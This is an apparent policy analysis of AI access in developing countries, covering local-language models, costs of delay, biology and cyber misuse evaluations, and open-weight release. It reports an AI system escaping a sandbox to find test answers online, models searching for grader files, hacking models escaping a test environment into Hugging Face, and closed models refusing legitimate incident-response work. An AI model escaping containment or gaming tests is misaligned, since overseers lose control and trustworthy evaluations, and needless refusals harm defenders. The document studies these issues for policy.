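Sunflower did less well in the last column, which shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science and history in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. It beat the original Qwen 3 (28.2%) but was far behind GPT-4o. Akera and colleagues had concentrated on translation and did little to prepare the model for such questions, so some of this gap may be easy to close. Volunteers also found that Sunflower did not understand slang and sometimes answered in a related language. In *Sunflower-14B*, Sunbird AI advises against relying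 on the model alone for medical or legal decisions.

For newer work, the developer used Gemma, Google's open-weight models. Munga explains that the smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on a phone, and can learn speech as well as text, which helps in areas where fewer people can read. These reasons are unrelated to which company leads the frontier. Sunbird AI has since published a newer Qwen version as well, so it still uses Alibaba's models.

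The Gemma version, still a preview, got about 16% of words wrong when transcribing speech in Swahili and 50% in Luganda, one of Uganda's main languages. Its developer, Sunbird AI, describes its results for the languages with the least data as "genuinely weak" in *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B* and tells users to have a speaker of the language check them.

Other small models have made similar gains. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on over 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health in Nigeria, and it scored 4.9% better than the original. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* that MORENA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 African languages, beat models eight times its size from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a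 language benchmark. At about 12 billion parameters, those rivals were small models too.

### Uses that may need the best models

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, projects that most customers will settle for cheaper models, except for agents that must be very reliable, new science and engineering, and regulated high-stakes uses. Development work includes all three exceptions and adds a fourth, work in languages with little training data.

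A stronger model's advantage seems to grow in lower-resource languages. In test scores for two 2024 models from Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, the stronger model led by 8.6 points in English (90.1% against 81.5%), 15.2 in Hindi, 22.9 in Swahili and 20.9 in Yoruba. A cheap model that is good enough for a clinic in London may therefore be inadequate for one in Ibadan. On *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of 7,500 questions and answers in 15 African languages, open-weight models got almost none of the open-ended questions about images right when people asked in an African language or by voice. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that Meditron-70B, the medical model in the Rwandan study, could not answer in Kinyarwanda. Chair (2026) argues in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* that such drops in accuracy become a safety issue in health care.

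Sunflower suggests a partial remedy. A local model can translate the question, a stronger hosted model can answer it, and the local model can translate the answer back. The farm chatbots in Kenya and Bihar work roughly this way. But this approach needs an internet connection, and any translation mistake carries over into the answer.

Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent that could do part of a radiologist's or an agronomist's job would be most valuable where there are very few of these specialists, and small differences in its reliability would matter much. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of tasks correctly, while one at 95% finishes only 36%. This assumes that nobody catches a mistake along the way, which is a fair assumption for a clinic with no specialist.

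Research on neglected diseases may gain the most from the newest models. Drug companies earn little from diseases that mainly affect poor people, so a model that made research much cheaper could matter more there than elsewhere. And if only the newest model can find a useful compound, an older one provides none of the benefit. The World Bank notes, though, that a company using AI to discover medicines may run short of capacity for human trials. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, getting the model later does patients little harm, but if none are waiting, a month's delay in discovery probably delays treatment by a month.

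### Putting a number on a delay

These cases support the opportunity-cost argument against caution, that delay has victims too. The size of the loss depends on what people can use in the meantime. A simple formula for clinics is:

Loss = visits per year × errors prevented per visit × (1 − share) × years of delay

"Errors prevented" is measured against using no AI, and "share" is the fraction of that effect an older model already achieves. In an invented example, a country has 10 million clinic visits a year, the new model would prevent 5 errors per 1,000 visits, an older model achieves 0.9 of that effect, and the new model is delayed by half a year. The loss is 10,000,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 2,500 errors that the new model would have prevented.

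| Share of the effect an older model achieves | Errors lost to a half-year delay |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 12,500 |
| 0 | 25,000 |

Lowering the share from 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies the loss by five. Based on the Rwandan scores, GPT-4o and o3-mini would be near the second row and DeepSeek R1 near the fourth, so a clinic with a good hosted model loses far less than one that depends on a weaker open-weight model. The last row describes a task that only the new model can do.

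The last row also gives the loss for a country whose clinics use no AI, and that loss continues after the new model comes out. In this example, getting the older model into those clinics half a year sooner would prevent 22,500 errors. That is nine times as many as releasing the new model half a year sooner would prevent in clinics that already have the older one.

The formula probably overstates the loss in some ways. It assumes that clinics would switch to a new model the day it is released, but Penda's trial did not use the newest one. A delay causes no loss if it falls within the time a ministry needs anyway for procurement and training. The formula also counts errors, and fewer errors in the notes did not produce a detectable improvement in Penda's patients. But it may understate the loss by covering only one use of AI, since a capable model might help in schools, tax offices and farms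 at once.

Economic growth gives a broader measure of what waiting costs. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. For an economy of $100 billion, the extra 0.8 points is worth $800 million in the first year. That gain comes from AI as a whole, so if older models could deliver nine tenths of it, a year without the newest ones would cost about $80 million.

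Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says in the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing countries do not need large models or big data centres, but that "they must hurry". He means that they must hurry with electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. This is a good argument against ministries that move slowly, but a much weaker one against a developer that spends three more months on safety tests.

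### One late model and a halt to the frontier

The loss from delaying one model ends when the model comes out. If a company holds back every new model for half a year, its customers stay half a year behind, and the loss recurs with each generation. With one new model a year and the numbers above, it would be a steady 2,500 errors a year.

Unlike the loss from a single delay, the loss from a halt to all frontier development grows each year, because existing models fall further behind the ones that would have been built. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year without a halt would have brought a model that prevents one more error per 1,000 visits than the previous year's model. With 10 million visits a year, the halt leads to 10,000 additional errors in its first year, 20,000 in its second and 150,000 over five years, or 60 times the loss from the single half-year delay. Progress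 might have slowed even without a halt, which would make the figure smaller. For agents and drug research it could be larger, if the missing models would have done things that no existing model can do.

Poor countries would still have every model that exists when the halt begins, and most of these countries have hardly begun to use them. Clinics could keep installing tools like AI Consult, and Sunbird AI could keep collecting radio transcripts. For the first few years, a lack of connectivity, staff and money would probably limit most health and farming services more than a lack of newer models would.

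But poor countries also benefit from the frontier indirectly. *The Price of Progress* suggests that the fast fall in prices at the top may be partly due to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, every new open-weight release also gives other developers a better starting point. Sunbird AI could build Sunflower because Alibaba published Qwen 3. If a halt covered only the largest training runs, much of this would continue for a while, since developers could keep improving smaller models. A halt that also stopped new open-weight releases would deprive Sunbird AI of its next starting point, and speakers of languages that big companies ignore would be among the first affected.

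## How wider access can raise frontier risks

Getting a capable model sooner can also cause harm, which may fall on people who don't use it. Wider access can raise frontier risk in four ways. More people can misuse a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them. Companies competing for foreign customers may take less care over safety. Public offices may let AI agents act when nobody on the staff can check them. Researchers have measured misuse and the spread of open-weight models in some detail, but the evidence on competition and on agents in public offices is mostly indirect.

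### Misuse by new users

The risk of misuse rises when a model gives someone who wants to do harm a skill they lacked. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen requests with separate software and ban customers who misuse it. If these safeguards fail, the attacker still needs materials, time and practical ability, and in biology practical ability seems to be a high barrier.

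In the experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), people without expertise wrote far better plans for recovering a virus with a frontier model than with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether models also help novices with laboratory work. Four of the 77 novices who could use language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, cloning DNA and producing virus, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered the novices or may have more than doubled their chances. The models did seem to help with growing cells. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% succeeded at this step with a model and 63% without.

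Models have improved since mid-2025, and the newest open-weight ones score well on tests of biology knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, including the company's own Beam, on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%. A score of 31% beats the median expert answering questions in their own field.

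Reflection also tested whether novices could gain this knowledge from a model. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree, and gave each five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with a model's help. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, mostly because one of them scored 56.

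Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The scores of zero support this for most people, but everyone in the trial had a model, so the trial cannot show what either model adds to an internet search. The score of 56 also matters more than the median, because an attack needs only one person to succeed.

People who already have laboratory skills may be a greater worry than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of scientists turning to Claude for work that might have helped someone build a biological weapon. The company blocked them voluntarily, since no law required it to (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Monitoring a hosted model can therefore catch some worrying users, though nobody knows how many it misses. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), these users had hidden their countries. Blocking whole countries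 would probably inconvenience honest users there more than it would stop people like these.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that once a model's weights are published, people who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist ordinary attempts. Before publication, the developer can test the model, delay its release or leave dangerous material out of its training. Afterwards, protection depends mainly on what defenders have prepared.

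How long they have depends on the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured this lag for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded beginner could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

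The institute then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on their own. Its simulated company network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and attacking it requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released. The headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

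The open-weight models were also much cheaper at the developers' advertised prices:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on a simulated network | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One narrow task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One narrow task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved | $12.50 | $0.28 |

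The study covers only hacking. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so the results probably underestimate them slightly. It also did not buy access to them from their developers, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised ones. The simulated networks have no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. A model may also stall in a network because it cannot plan over many steps, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

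CAISI (2026) similarly rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. But it rated the model's general ability close to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which was six months older. A single lag figure for open-weight models therefore leaves out some variation between skills, and the lag may be shorter for hacking than for the skills a clinic wants.

AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that closed models had made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The next test suggested that they were still some way behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 recent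 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never produced an attack that let it run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users in June, but by November anyone could download a model that attacked these networks about as well. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the counts. On a small network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attack had to start from outside, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did.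 Neither got into the most secure network in 12 attempts each. With so few attempts, the tests could easily have missed modest differences between the models, and AISI did not test skills such as turning a newly found flaw into a working attack.

The capability lag was about four and a half months, within the range that AISI measured in July. But an open-weight model four months behind the frontier is much more dangerous now than one was in 2025, because frontier models have become so much more capable.

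Developers have begun to take precautions before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Moonshot went further and removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks and a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. They offer some protection, since users can't restore missing knowledge as easily as they can undo a trained refusal, but the released model refused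 none of AISI's tasks.

In biology, too, open-weight models are close behind closed ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, puts the general capability lag at around four months. SecureBio also tested 52 models on 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Newer open-weight models may do better. When Reflection ran the same questions with different graders, Beam refused 64.6% and the best open-weight model 77.1%. These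 refusal rates are for the models as released, before any tampering.

### Competition for foreign markets

A company that wants programmers in Nairobi or Jakarta to build on its models has a reason to release good ones early, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. Laws that apply to all of them could limit this pressure, and so could customers who ask about safety before buying.

Such pressure shows most clearly in how companies justify releases. Reflection judged that Beam adds no material biological risk because other open-weight models can do much the same. Moonshot says that it tries not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. It reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on its hacking test, above the 81% scored by Moonshot's own Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but the risks from a series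 of such releases can add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned. This can happen even if no company is reckless.

This is evidence of competition between developers in general, but much weaker evidence that demand from developing countries makes them hurry. The sums involved suggest that such demand has very little effect. At four cents per patient, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would bring a provider about $16,000, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to train. Large middle-income markets such as India could matter more, and companies may want users abroad for influence as well as revenue. Still, rivalry between the United States and China would probably drive most of the race even if no African ministry ever bought a model. Moonshot and Z.ai also took their precautions while competing hard, so competition does not always prevent developers from taking precautions.

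### Agents in public offices

AI agents become a danger when an office lets them act instead of advise, for example by approving benefit payments or changing land records. Narrow permissions can limit the damage from a mistake, as can requiring a person to approve each payment. Both safeguards need staff who understand what the agent is doing.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

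Some agents also look for shortcuts instead of doing a task as intended. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in August 2026 to find the answers to its test online. During Reflection's biology tests, Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched the test computer for files that might contain instructions for graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful. If a benefits office told such an agent to shorten the queue, it might close difficult cases without resolving them.

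These examples come from test environments, and an office paying the wrong people would be an administrative failure rather than a catastrophe. Such a failure could become a frontier risk if many offices relied on the same agent and nobody could tell it had gone wrong, or if an agent kept its access after someone tried to remove it. Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Penda's officers often left red alerts unresolved, and several rounds of review missed the invented sources in South Africa's draft AI policy. Offices in rich countries make the same kind of mistake, but are more likely to have an auditor or technical department that notices.

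### Risk by form of access

How much risk wider access adds depends mostly on the form it takes. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Form of access | Misuse by new users | Loss of control over weights | Pressure to race | Agents with little oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hosted app, such as AI Consult | Very low, since users cannot ask for whatever they like | None | Very low | Low while the app only advises |
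| General API access | Moderate, though the provider can monitor and ban | None unless someone steals the weights | Low, rising with sales | Depends on what customers build |
| Open weights | High near the frontier, low for old or weak models | Complete and permanent | Moderate, since each release raises the baseline | Depends on users, and the developer cannot step in |
| Shared computing power | Depends on the model, though the owner can vet users | None for existing hosted models, but users can keep weights they train | Low for small grants, higher if it creates a new frontier developer | Depends on users, though the owner can cut them off |

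An attacker who got a job at one of Penda's clinics could type a patient's notes into the record system and read AI Consult's comments on the diagnosis and treatment. That is a poor way to get help with a virus or a computer attack. Anyone who wanted GPT-4o for that purpose in 2025 could have opened ChatGPT at home, so the clinic's tool added almost nothing to what the attacker could already do. Someone who stole the software's credentials and used them to send other requests would get only what any paying customer can buy, and OpenAI could cancel the credentials.

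A clinic's login would be worth stealing if it gave access to a model that the public cannot use, or an exemption from the usual safeguards. The clinic would then have to protect the login. Most clinics don't need such a model or exemption.

The risk from shared computing power is harder to rate. Moonshot's newest models have nearly 3 trillion parameters, and few people own enough chips to run them. A grant of computing time to a university could therefore give a dishonest user a capability that the downloaded model alone does not provide. But the grant adds less than it might seem to, because anyone can pay to use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own API, and AISI found that the model refused nothing when it tested the model through an API.

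### Safeguards that stop legitimate work

Safeguards can also block legitimate users. SecureBio tested for this with 144 harmless biology questions, some of them close to dangerous topics. Almost every model answered nearly all of them, and the most restrictive answered 75%. The refused questions were mostly those closest to dangerous topics. These results suggest that students and nurses will rarely be refused, but researchers working on Ebola or Lassa fever ask many questions close to dangerous topics, so models probably refuse them far more often.

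Some of that blocking is deliberate. Of the 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the public, 149 concern research that could help patients or be misused, and SecureBio thinks verified researchers should get answers to them. Few arrangements for this exist, so a Ugandan virologist gets the same refusal as an anonymous user. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, there is little guidance on access for verified researchers, and most policies treat a model as either public or private.

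Making a model more cautious usually makes it less useful, but how much varies. During one stage of Beam's safety training, the model got 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. The next stage reversed most of this. As released, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones on Reflection AI's general safety test. In an earlier experiment, Reflection made the model it used for safety training five times as large. Wrongful refusals nearly halved, while performance on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. More capable models seem better at judging which questions are dangerous, so clinics and laboratories that must use small, cheap models may face more wrongful refusals or weaker protection. Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse almost 30% more of SecureBio's dangerous questions without doing worse on the harmless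 ones.

Model refusals can hinder security teams as they do virologists. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that its hacking test could not be completed, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A Nigerian bank testing its own systems could therefore get more help from GLM-5.2, but so could a thief. Governments may also restrict access. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, which defenders abroad need as much as attackers do.

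SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are free. If so, refusals mostly burden honest users, since a determined attacker will download an open model instead. This seems too pessimistic about safeguards on the newest models, because attackers will have nothing equally good to download for several months. The argument also seems to assume that honest users can switch easily, when they may not have the chips or engineers to do so. Strict safeguards make the most sense on models well ahead of the best open-weight ones, and now protect very little on a model like GPT-4o.

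### Whether developing countries are more exposed

The United Nations panel thinks that developing countries are more vulnerable because they can absorb less damage. Direct evidence of AI misuse in these countries is scarce. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram, the militant group in Nigeria, uses AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages. The group uses mostly closed models, whose providers can monitor their customers, but this did not prevent the misuse. The example is little evidence of what the newest models add, since planning an ambush does not obviously need one, but it does show that armed groups in poor countries already use AI.

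Whether a cyberattack succeeds depends a lot on how well the target is protected. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into networks with planted weaknesses but failed against the one with no known weakness. A district hospital running old, unpatched software is more like the networks it broke into. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

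Price may matter as much. Faisal reports that each successful Kimi run cost around $42. Three in ten runs succeeded at the easier network, so if the failed runs cost the same, each break-in there cost about $140. Few criminals would spend 20 hours of an expert's time attacking a small clinic, but many might spend $140, especially if they can attack hundreds at once.

Many poor countries, however, still have less to attack. Hackers have little to gain where clinics keep paper records and most schools are offline, and criminals who want a ransom prefer victims who can pay. Exposure grows with development, because each new digital record system is another target and donors often pay for the software but not for years of maintenance. AI can also improve defences. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention,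 and the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Such uses help only organisations that have someone to fix what the model finds.

A pandemic would reach countries whether or not they had any computers. Poor countries would have fewer staff to treat the sick, so they have a strong interest in keeping the most dangerous biological capabilities out of circulation. But they gain little from being denied access to AI. An open-weight model is the same file in Lagos and London, and a rule that kept hosted models out of Nigeria would not protect Nigerians from an attacker elsewhere.

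AISI expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open weights during 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models have already broken into the most secure of its three networks in every run they completed. Ministries that patch their machines now would be much safer against Kimi K3.1 Pro, but patching may not be enough in a year or so.

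## Open-weight release as a way to equal access

If developers stopped publishing the weights of strong models, ministries would have more time to patch their machines. But many people who build AI tools in poor countries would see this as a loss, because they consider open weights the fairest form of access available. Their reasons are cost, control of data, language, permanence, and a say in how AI develops.

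The provider of a hosted model charges for each use. It usually also requires a credit card from a bank it trusts, which excludes billions of people, as Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. Someone who downloads the weights pays only for computers, electricity and staff. One Kenyan entrepreneur adapted a Chinese open-weight model to search about a million legal documents, and spent about $25,000 building and maintaining the system. The entrepreneur estimates that a commercial American model such as Claude could have cost over $1 million, according to 张 (2026), in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on the New York Times. Light users save much less, if anything. GPT-4o would cost Penda's clinics only about $16,000 a year, and a server with an engineer to maintain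 it could easily cost more.

Running a model locally also keeps data on the user's own machines. China Daily (2026) reports that Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at a Kenyan university, considers control the main advantage of Chinese open-weight models, because African teams can host them locally. For some users privacy matters more than price. Gladstein describes a dissident who needs help planning a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT, her questions are stored on a company's servers and a government can demand them, whereas questions to a model running on her laptop never leave it.

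Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model on any language, as Sunbird AI did with Qwen to make Sunflower. Sunbird AI had tried models from Meta and Google, but Qwen understood the team's target languages better, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). Munga notes that the provider of a hosted model decides how far customers can customise it.

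A downloaded model also keeps working if access to hosted models is cut off. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. A copy of Qwen on a server in Kampala would have kept running during such a ban.

The last claim for open weights is about power. Giandana Gigena (2026) writes in *Openness in AI development*, published for the digital-rights group Access Now, that openness can give people more agency over AI and lead to long-term independence. Ugandan researchers who have the weights can test how a model treats Luganda speakers, publish what they find and correct their own copy. This is the weakest of the five claims, because Alibaba still decides what goes into the next version of Qwen.

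### Who wants open weights, and why

张 reports that some African developers compare using an American model to renting a house and using a Chinese one to owning a home. With the Chinese model, they gain a product they can sell without paying a supplier for every use. Governments gain bargaining power. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, wants African countries to draw on the strengths of both the United States and China. Njaaga (2026) reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that Kenyan researchers want African governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models instead of importing finished technology.

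The companies that publish weights have commercial reasons. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, explains that Alibaba gives Qwen away to bring customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, and the K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. China's government also gains influence. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, President Xi Jinping urged countries in July 2026 to seize the opportunity of open-source AI, a day after 29 countries set up a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

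In the same month, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 200 other organisations signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when people run local copies, regardless of who made the model. According to Gladstein, it has also acquired Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Kenyan lawyers can use Alibaba's model to search their documents regardless of why the company released it, so its commercial motives don't defeat the argument that open weights widen access. They do make future releases less certain, since a company that publishes weights to win customers may stop once it has them.

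### What developers download

A derivative is a model made by training or repackaging an existing one. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face hosted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims that Qwen has over 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count.

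Download counts vary even more. Rai reports over 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) count 942 million for Qwen over more than two years, up to March 2026. Qwen's downloads grew quickly, but even at February's rate of 154 million a month, they would total only about 920 million in six months. Most of the gap probably arises because Lambert and Brand track only about 1,500 of the main language models.

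Neither figure measures use well. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night counts 365 times a year, while a hospital that copies a model once and uses it for thousands of patients counts once. Many derivatives are of little use to anyone but their makers. About half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Lambert and Brand nevertheless find the same trend in other measures. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

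None of these counts shows where the users live. The best evidence for Africa is a New York Times report, quoted by Human Progress, that thousands of developers across the continent turned to Chinese models within a year. This shows demand, but thousands of developers among well over a billion people is far from equal access.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Moonshot's newest models are about 300 times that size. A rule aimed only at the largest open releases would therefore leave most current downloads unaffected at first, but it would have some effect over time because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

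### Computers, skills and data

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and can run on a good laptop. One with 3 trillion parameters stored the same way needs about 1.5 terabytes, which requires a cluster of expensive chips. Gladstein, a strong supporter of open weights, concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need.

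Users can get around this by paying a host to run the model. Any host with enough chips can run an open model, so hosts have to compete on price, and a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts and keep the same model. But the customer's data then goes to the host, and a clause like Moonshot's gives the developer some say over the largest hosts. For a clinic, a very large open model is then much like a hosted one with a choice of suppliers. A government could avoid sending the data to an outside host by running a shared server for its hospitals, if it can afford one.

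Open weights also do not provide engineers or local data. *Europe and Open Source AI* argues that access to open models does not by itself bring knowledge or the ability to replace a supplier. If this is a problem for Europe, it is a bigger one for a ministry without engineers. At a panel in February 2026, Astha Kapoor warned that in the global South, openness can become a story about adoption that diverts money from structural problems and turns countries into test-beds for foreign models, according to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*.

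Sunflower is the best reply to this objection. Its makers collected their own data and learned more by working on the model than they could have with a closed one. This reply holds for Uganda, which already had such a team, but hardly applies to a country without one.

Sharma objects that a country can keep its copy of an open model such as Qwen forever but still depends on the supplier for a better one. Users can reduce this risk by switching between suppliers. Sunbird AI has built on both Qwen and Google's Gemma, and developers of regional models in Southeast Asia have deliberately used a mix of American and Chinese base models. Sharma agrees that the dependence is shallow today, but worries that it will deepen as more tools are built for Chinese models and more engineers are trained to use them.

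Lambert and Brand's figures give some support to both views. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, the kind of concentration Sharma fears. But Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%, so developers have quickly abandoned a leading supplier before.

### One file for clinics and attackers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can undo a model's safety training by training it further on a small number of harmful examples, which they can even prompt the model to write. Most criminals lack the skill to do this to a large model, but one capable team can do it and upload the modified model for everyone else.

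Supporters answer that critics should consider marginal risk, and that open weights help defenders too. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, makes this case in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). In July 2026, experimental hacking models belonging to OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs for the responders because the work looked like hacking, so the responders used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

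The case shows that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that weights must be open, since a closed developer could also solve the problem by verifying security teams in advance. In biology, the defender's advantage may not exist. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wants testing to settle the question. So far, nobody has shown that open weights help defenders as much against a pathogen as they did against a break-in.

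The objection that open weights help attackers is weak for the small models that make up most downloads. Sunflower, for example, is of little help to someone planning a bioterrorist attack or other crime. The objection is serious for the few models near the frontier.

### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both sell closed models and would gain from limits on free competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up shielding the largest companies. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

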